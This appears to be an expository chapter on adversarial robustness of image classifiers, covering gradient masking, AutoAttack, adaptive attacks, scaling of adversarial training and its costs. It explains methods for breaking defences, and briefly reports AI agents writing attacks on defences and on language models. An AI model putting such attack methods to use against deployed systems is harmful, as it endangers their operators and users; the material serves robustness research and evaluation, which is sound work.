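A defence can stop gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless, even when adversarial examples are still plentiful. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to find an adversarial example. But a change of 0.1 does change the rounded value, so the network is about as easy to fool as before.

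Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for these cases and found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative. The attacker can run the defence as it is but compute the gradient as if that step were a similar smooth function. Rounding barely changes an image, so the attacker can simply treat it as doing nothing.
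- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence randomly alters the image or the network. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence feeds an image through a network many times in a row. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains. The attacker can often restate the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through all the rounds.

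Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from papers at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. Each was claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% under the threat models that the defences' inventors had chosen. They partly broke the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

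The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues found no evidence against the original claims for it. The other defence, cascade adversarial training, relies mainly on one-step attacks, which take less computation. A defence without obfuscated gradients is easier to test but can still be weak, and this one kept only 15% accuracy at ε = 0.015, about half the limit.

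### Warning signs, and why they are not enough

Some defences mask gradients without their inventors noticing. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of this:

1. One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks fall short of 100% success even with no limit on the change. (An attacker with no limit could replace the whole image.)
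4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. Raising the perturbation limit doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

Each sign indicates that a gradient-based attack is doing worse than it should. For example, a white-box attacker can use any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack does better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack must have gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues noted that Mądry and colleagues had already run all of these tests on their networks.

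Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might miss some cases. Other researchers still used it as a checklist, and claimed that a defence with none of the signs did not get its robustness from masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample called Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which shows none of the five signs. PNI combines adversarial training with random noise in the network's weights, and the network learns how much noise to use.

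Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without PNI on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at ε = 4/255. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the noise seemed to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the PNI network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. Its remaining robustness came from the adversarial training.

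### AutoAttack

By 2020, attacks had broken so many defences that it was hard to know which published figures to trust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack as a test that anyone could run in the same way, without tuning it for each defence. An image counts as broken if any of AutoAttack's four attacks finds an adversarial example for it.

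Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy.

The other version uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), because cross-entropy stops working when a network is extremely confident. In its basic form, the new loss is

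DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.14 and the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If someone multiplies all the logits by 100, the network gives the same answers as before. But it now assigns the wrong classes probabilities so tiny that a computer rounds them to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy disappears with them. The DLR loss is still −0.5, and its gradient remains usable. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

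The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that gives a wrong answer and checks whether that change is within the limit. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to a wrong answer. It uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't affect it.

Using different attacks matters because each can fail badly by itself. One of the defences that Croce and Hein tested, k-winners-take-all, switches off all but the most active units in each layer. FAB failed on every image that this network classified correctly, leaving its accuracy at 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. On another network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.7%, while all four attacks together reduced it to 40.2%.

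Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, the difference was only 0.03 points, and the original test had used PGD with 180 restarts. They tested randomised defences separately. The table shows some results from both groups, at the usual limits of 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

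| Defence | Dataset | Published accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | MNIST | 89.6% | 88.5% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial training with additional data | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Feature scattering | CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 29.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 18.5% |
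| JEM, a randomised defence | CIFAR-10 | 47.6% | 9.9% |

Under stronger attacks, PGD training and close relatives such as TRADES mostly lost one to five percentage points of accuracy. TRADES adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Several other defences lost more than half of their published accuracy, and one MNIST defence fell from 64.3% to zero.

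However, some methods called adversarial training did not hold up under stronger attacks. Feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training both train on altered images, but they use methods other than PGD to alter them. Their published robust accuracy was well above the 47.0% published for PGD training, but AutoAttack reversed the ranking, putting both well below PGD training's 44.0%.

The best specialised white-box attack on the CIFAR-10 challenge network had already reduced its accuracy to 44.03%. AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04% without any adjustment for this network. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, achieved most of this reduction by itself, bringing accuracy down to 44.28%.

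### The failed claim about ℓ2 changes

Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on the MNIST challenge network. It left 88.56% accuracy, while the best gradient-based attack left 90.57%. This second warning sign means the network masks its gradients a little. The sign is absent on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack left 53.10% and the best gradient-based attack left 44.28%. The masking hardly matters under the ℓ∞ limit, where a slightly better attack changes accuracy by only a point or two, but it caused a serious error under the ℓ2 norm.

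The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can spread a small change over the whole image or make large changes to a few pixels. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only against ℓ∞ changes, but reported that it also had "quite good accuracy" under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 4.5. They noted that changes of about this size could confuse people. That should have raised doubts about the result, because good accuracy on digits that people can't read more likely means that PGD failed to find the network's errors than that the network is robust.

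The likely cause is the threshold filters in the network's first layer. With the illustrative numbers from the previous section, such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below 0.5, so the gradient for a black background pixel is zero. Under the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 this reflects real robustness, because the attacker can't push a black pixel past 0.5. But an ℓ2 limit of 4.5 lets the attacker turn 20 black pixels completely white (√20 ≈ 4.47), which is enough for a new stroke across much of a digit.

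PGD can't find that stroke because following the gradient doesn't brighten any black pixel. A random start rarely helps either, because an ℓ2 change of 4.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels is about 0.16 per pixel, which is too little to pass the threshold.

In a later revision of their paper, Mądry and colleagues corrected the claim. They tried the boundary attack, which starts from an image the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, using only the network's answers. This attack was much more successful than PGD. They concluded that PGD had greatly overestimated the network's ℓ2 robustness, and suggested that the threshold filters were masking the gradients.

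Adversarial training can unintentionally teach a network to mask its gradients. The ℓ∞ findings held up because many attacks, including some that don't use gradients, produced similar results, whereas the ℓ2 claim was based only on PGD.

### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack treats every defence the same way, so it can miss weaknesses that a person would spot. An adaptive attack is one somebody designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. Averaging over the noise in PNI is a simple example. In 2020, one team designed adaptive attacks for thirteen published defences and found that most of them added no robustness. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

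RobustBench, the public benchmark, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the leading adversarially trained networks, the two figures are almost the same. One network's accuracy is 66.11% under AutoAttack and 66.10% under the best known attack, and another's is 65.88% and 65.87%. The gap is much wider for a defence based on a neural ordinary differential equation, which transforms an image continuously instead of through a fixed number of layers. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% after a further attack.

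Adversarial training probably holds up better because an adaptive attacker has little to adapt to. The defence changes only the network's weights and adds no noise, filter or detector to work around, and a standard white-box attack already uses full knowledge of the network. PGD training also attacks the network fairly strongly at every step, so a weakness that PGD can easily find will raise the training loss.

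*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes research in which TRADES masked gradients at certain settings of the batch size, learning rate and penalty. It also describes an attack called Margin Decomposition, which beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is therefore still an upper bound, even for methods with a good record.

Newer kinds of defence have collapsed in the same way. Diffusion-based purification uses an image generator to clean up each input before it reaches the classifier. According to Talluri, earlier tests of it computed the gradients incorrectly and tried too few random draws. When researchers corrected both problems in 2025, its robustness collapsed, even in versions that take a majority vote over several cleaned images.

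### Automated and AI-run testing

Software now largely automates the choice of attacks. Talluri's framework contains more than 50 attacks and checks for masked gradients before it starts the attacks that need the most computation. It also includes a score that measures how well the network separates the classes internally and is about 30 times faster to compute than running PGD. On CIFAR-10 networks, rankings by this score correlated with AutoAttack's rankings at 0.81 or higher. This is good enough to pick out networks for closer testing, but too rough to rank networks that differ by only a few points.

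Adaptive attacks are harder to automate because somebody has to understand the defence first. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could write such attacks. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on testing robustness. An agent received the code for a defence and had to write an attack on 1,000 images. The agent succeeded if its attack reduced the model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unmodified images.

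On the simplified defences, the best agent used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 18 of 24, or 75%. On the published defences, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of 51, or about 22%. Most of its failures came before the attack, since it got only 31 of the 51 defences into a usable form and obtained gradients for only 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of the software library, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in it. A defence may therefore have survived this test only because its code was hard to work with.

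These results don't help much in judging adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues included only one or a few versions of it, because an attack on one version would very likely work on the others, and their overall figures don't separate it from other defences. Their definition of success is also a poor fit, since an attack has to reduce accuracy to less than half of its clean level. For the CIFAR-10 challenge network, which has 87.14% clean accuracy, that means below 43.57%. AutoAttack reduces the network's accuracy to 44.04%, so it would narrowly fail, even though it causes errors on nearly half of the images that the network normally gets right.

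AI agents have improved a lot since early 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), they designed new attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods. Those attacks targeted language models, so they don't change the figures for adversarially trained image classifiers.

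## How robust are the best adversarially trained networks today?

The best adversarially trained networks classify about 75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, compared with 44% for the original PGD-trained network. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the best score is about 71%. Better training methods explain part of the improvement, but most of it comes from more training images, larger networks and longer training.

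The highest published scores appear to belong to two vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10, although one of its tables gives 74.94%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, at 73.71%, is a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

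| Dataset | Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy | Parameters | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | 95.76% | 302 million | CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 93.68% | about 365 million | CIFAR-10 and 300 million synthetic |
| ImageNet | ViT-g/14, Wang and colleagues | 71.0% | 83.9% | 1,013 million | ImageNet and about 1.3 billion from the web |
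| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.56% | 78.92% | 197 million | ImageNet (1.28 million) |

The size of the WideResNet-94-16 is extrapolated from smaller networks of the same width. The Swin-L, another transformer, scores almost the same as the best ImageNet network in *RobustBench*'s downloadable collection, which scores 59.68%.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives a higher record for CIFAR-10, 75.28%, for a network with an added operation called MeanSparse. But RobustBench also lists a stronger attack that gets around the operation's unhelpful gradients and lowers the network's accuracy to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so the operation seems to have hindered AutoAttack without making the network more robust.

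Typical scores are much lower than these. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's survey average 53.4%, and the 30 ImageNet networks average 46.7%. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues' best network scores only 44.07%.

### The TRADES loss

PGD training uses only the altered images. In 2019, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, a loss that treats accuracy on clean images and stability under attack as separate goals:

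min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x. The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image, which rewards correct answers. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the network's output the most, and training reduces that change. β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

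Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one has a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered image. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with β = 5 the total loss is about 1.24. PGD training would use only the altered image, for a loss of 0.51. A network that gave every image the same probabilities would have a divergence of zero, but its first term would be large.

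On RobustBench, the original TRADES network scores 53.08%, nine points above the PGD-trained network with the same architecture. The TRADES loss may explain only part of this difference, because the two networks also differed in other aspects of training, and later PGD-trained networks closed the gap.

The choice of β has little effect on robustness, at least in networks trained on plenty of data. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and was never below 70.69%. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%.

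### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed how much damage can come from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the test images falls even as the network keeps improving on adversarial versions of its training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a large network can learn to resist attacks on those images in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

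Early stopping is a simple remedy in which the researcher keeps the weights that did best under attack on held-out images. One earlier method, described by Wu and colleagues, holds out 1,024 training images and attacks them with 40 steps of PGD in every epoch.

Rice and colleagues' network scores 53.42% on RobustBench, slightly more than TRADES. The comparison isn't exact because their network is twice as wide, but it suggests that much of the nine-point gap between TRADES and the original PGD network came from differences in training other than the loss.

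Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, also reduces overfitting. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a small amount of smoothing raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.52% to 71.07%.

Early stopping may be unnecessary with enough training images. Wu and colleagues trained their best network for 10,000 epochs with 50 million synthetic images and used the final weights.

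### Unlabelled and synthetic images

Adding images is the most direct remedy for overfitting, and the new images don't need human labels. Researchers can train a standard classifier on the labelled images, use it to label new ones, and then run adversarial training on both sets. Wrong labels do some harm, but the second term of TRADES doesn't use labels, so even a mislabelled image can help train the network to keep its output stable.

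The clearest measurement comes from a 2020 paper by Sven Gowal and colleagues, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. According to RobustBench, their WideResNet-70-16 had a robust accuracy of 57.14% and a clean accuracy of 85.29% when trained without additional images, and 65.87% and 91.10% when trained with them.

From 2021, synthetic images largely replaced additional real ones. Most came from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then make new images from pure noise, step by step. Gowal's group trained the same kind of network with 100 million such images and reached 66.10%, slightly more than with additional real images. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* raised this to 70.69% with half as many synthetic images from a better diffusion model.

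A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 can still help. One likely reason is that it produces plausible variations missing from the training set, so the classifier has to stay stable around many more points and can't rely on memorising the 50,000 training images.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect by varying the share of synthetic images while keeping the network and the length of training the same. These are some of their results under 40 steps of PGD:

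| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The gain of 17 points is probably larger than it would be for a WideResNet, because transformers need a lot of data. The last row shows that the network hardly needs real images if the synthetic ones are good enough. Bartoldson and colleagues found much the same with a WideResNet, which reached 71.7% under AutoAttack after training on synthetic images alone.

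### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, which changes more slowly than the first. After each training step, the update is

average ← 0.995 · average + 0.005 · current weights,

and the finished classifier uses the average. The setting of 0.995 is Bartoldson and colleagues' choice, and it means that the last few hundred steps count most. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations of individual updates, and it seems to slow robust overfitting.

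The gain from averaging depends on the rest of the training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which used no additional data, averaging added six points to PGD training. On RobustBench, two networks from one 2021 paper, both trained with additional data, differ by only about one point (61.56% without averaging and 62.54% with it). Averaging and additional data may partly solve the same problem, which could explain the smaller gain.

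### Larger networks and longer training

Larger networks help most when there are enough images to train them. In Gowal and colleagues' 2020 experiments with additional data, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, raised the RobustBench score from 62.76% to 65.87%. In a 2021 paper that used a million synthetic images, the same change added 3.5 points, but moving on to a WideResNet-106-16 added only another 0.4.

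Wu and colleagues measured the effects of model size and training time separately. Their smaller transformer, with 85 million parameters, scored 71.31% after 2,000 epochs. Switching to the larger transformer added 0.9 points, while training the smaller one for 6,000 epochs added 1.2 points. The larger transformer reached its record score after 10,000 epochs, 2.8 points above its score at 2,000.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet, with far more data. To reduce computation, they first trained on small versions of the images, mostly with a one-step attack, and then fine-tuned briefly at full resolution with a three-step attack. Using three steps in the first stage as well doubled that stage's computation but gave the same robust accuracy, 52.5%. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each image to its caption as encoded by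 a separate language network.

The table shows the rise in robust accuracy, measured under a 20-step PGD attack. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers of increasing size, and ImageNet-21K is a dataset of about 13 million labelled images.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images seen in the first stage | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 54.7% |
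| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.3 billion web images | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Training on more varied images added 1.4 points for ViT-L, even though it saw the same total number of images, counting repeats. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points with ImageNet alone but 2.2 points with the larger dataset, so a bigger network helped little by itself here.

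The record ImageNet network used about 12 times as much computation as the previous best. Wang and colleagues estimate that the same training would have taken about 20 times more computation without their two-stage method. The improved method helped a lot in this case, mainly by making training at that scale practical.

### How much came from better methods?

The best RobustBench entry that uses no additional real or synthetic images scores 58.09%, which is 14 points above the original PGD network and 17 points below Wu and colleagues' record. Roughly, the first 14 points of the total gain come from better training methods and somewhat larger networks. The other 17 come mostly from additional data, together with the larger networks and longer training that make use of it.

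Changing the training method also seems to help less when there is plenty of data. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from 2020, makes small harmful changes to the weights as well as the images during training. Without additional data it scores 56.17%, three points more than TRADES on the same architecture. With additional data it scores 60.04%, only half a point more than an earlier network of the same size. These comparisons use separately trained networks, so other differences may contribute.

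More recent changes have improved large-data training by similarly small amounts. Revising the divergence term in TRADES raised a WideResNet-28-10's score from 67.31% to 67.73%, with 20 million synthetic images in both cases. Redesigning the WideResNet-70-16 raised its score from 70.69% to 71.07%.

The switch to transformers may be an exception. With 50 million synthetic images and 2,000 epochs, a transformer trained by Wu and colleagues beat a WideResNet-70-16 with three times as many parameters, 71.31% to 70.69%. They also changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. To check whether this explained the result, they trained a smaller WideResNet with the new optimiser, and its score rose by only 0.1 points. But the transformer trained very poorly with the old optimiser, so its advantage depends on combining the architecture with the new one.

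### The 2024 scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more scale would eventually solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. From more than 200 runs, they fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack, known as scaling laws. For synthetic images of perfect quality, one of these is

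loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but 0.48 remains however large they become. The loss here is the TRADES loss, and a second fit converts it to accuracy: accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the loss is 0.68 and the accuracy is about 74%. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times the computation and raises accuracy to 81%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 85%. With no limit on either, accuracy approaches 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance, which they also put at around 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of the time.

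The 90% ceiling is uncertain, mainly because it is extrapolated far beyond any network yet trained. It also assumes perfect synthetic images. With the best generator in the study, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 84%. An alternative formula in the study has a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which converts to about 87%. These accuracies are for a PGD attack, which typically gives results about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack.

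The formulas were more immediately useful for choosing network sizes. They showed that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, using the same total computation, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They produced their 73.71% network by scaling up further.

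### Do the altered images still show the right class?

Under AutoAttack, the 73.71% network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues showed these altered images to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, a language model that can also classify images. The people classified about 64% of them correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people classified all the other altered images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling law.

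The proposed explanation is that some altered images no longer show their original class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The other invalid images were too unclear to classify. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

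The benchmark marks every answer against the original label, so if an attack makes a horse look like a different animal to people, a classifier that agrees with them loses points. A score of 100% would therefore not be a sensible goal at ε = 8/255, even though that limit on pixel changes is supposed to keep the class unchanged.

But the 10% figure for human error is a rough estimate, based on only three raters, all from the research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, which are tiny and often hard to recognise, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. People might well also make mistakes on the 7,371 images that the study assumes they would get right, which would raise the figure. And AutoAttack designed the changes to fool this network, so an attack aimed at people could cause more human errors. The close match between the two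 figures of about 90% may be partly a coincidence.

### What has happened since

Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the 73.71% network by 1.26 points despite having fewer parameters and training on fewer, lower-quality synthetic images. Both networks trained for the equivalent of 10,000 epochs. The scaling laws had covered only WideResNets, and Bartoldson and colleagues had called for tests on transformers. The new result suggests that a better architecture can gain more robustness from the same data, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling is any higher. Wu and colleagues expect that training on the better synthetic images would improve their network further.

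Progress on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has otherwise slowed. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, found that its entries dated from 2018 to 2024.

Other recent work looks at scale without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of its attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a network's parameters. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that it fell by only about 3% for each tenfold increase in training data. However, these attacks, such as random noise, masks, pasted objects and changes of style, did not use the network's gradients. The standard network on RobustBench scores 0% against AutoAttack, so these results don't mean that scale can replace adversarial training.

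Researchers are still making small networks more robust by changing the method alone. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) modifies how a network's units respond. This raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy against an ensemble of attacks on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Judging by adversarial weight perturbation, the gain may be much smaller for large networks trained on hundreds of millions of images.

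## What does adversarial training cost, and what does it leave unprotected?

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than standard networks do, and training them takes many times more computation. They resist the kind of change used in training but are much weaker against larger changes and often have almost no defence against other kinds, such as rotations.

### Lower accuracy on clean images

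Papers on adversarial training usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how well a standard network would have done. Bunzel compared each of 186 networks on the *RobustBench* leaderboard with the best standard network on the same dataset and with a standard network of the same or a similar architecture. The last two columns show how far the robust networks fall behind on average, in percentage points.

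| Dataset and limit | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best standard network | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The gap between a robust network and a standard network of matched architecture better measures how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the best standard networks often have quite different designs. About half of the matches are only approximate. With exact matches alone, the gaps are 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points. These gaps may still understate the loss, since about a quarter of the robust networks for the ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had additional training data.

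The best CIFAR-10 networks lose much less clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' transformer, which is not in Bunzel's survey, reaches 95.76%, 3.7 points below the best standard network.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation limit. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several limits. Clean accuracy was 95.1% with standard training, 93.1% at 1/255, 88.5% at 4/255 and 84.1% at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 75.4% to 55.6%.

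Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks happen. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network had 0% accuracy and the network adversarially trained at that limit had 43.1%. An attacker would therefore have to alter about one image in five before the adversarially trained network made fewer mistakes overall. But an error caused by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one.

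### Must robust networks be less accurate?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can come from the data itself. In their example, each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1.

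Suppose there are 900 weak features and η is 0.1. The sign of one weak feature matches the label 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.1 to −0.1, towards the wrong label. The average then gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

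A classifier with 99% clean accuracy cannot also have good robust accuracy here. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs, so to reach 99% the classifier must get at least four-fifths of those right by relying on the weak features instead. By shifting the weak features, the attacker can make any of the other 95% look exactly like one of these misleading inputs. The classifier is then wrong at least four-fifths of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

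If the strong feature matches the label with probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. This limit comes from the data distribution, so more training data doesn't raise it.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes are too far apart for this argument to apply. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each training image and the nearest one from another class. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212. If each image can change by at most 0.031, two images can move only 0.062 closer together, so the allowed regions around them don't overlap. The same was true of MNIST and, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, of two other datasets.

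Separation of this kind guarantees that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input the class of the nearest image. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from the original and more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The classes in the example from Tsipras and colleagues aren't separated, because they follow normal distributions, which have no outer edge and therefore overlap.

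However, building this classifier requires every possible image in each class. With only a sample, a new photograph of a frog may be closer to a training image of a truck than to any training image of a frog. The proof therefore shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

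Yang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 93.5% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3%. Its clean accuracy barely changed and, at 84.7%, remained below the 93.8% of a standard network.

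The measurements also cover only images in the datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people no longer saw the original class in some images altered within the 8/255 limit, so some conflict between clean and robust accuracy may remain even with unlimited data. But synthetic images have improved both by a large amount, which suggests that much of today's trade-off comes from too little data.

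### The cost in computation

PGD training with k attack steps takes k + 1 gradient passes (each a forward and backward run through the network) per batch, while standard training takes one. Mądry and colleagues' settings require 8 passes per batch for CIFAR-10 and 41 for MNIST.

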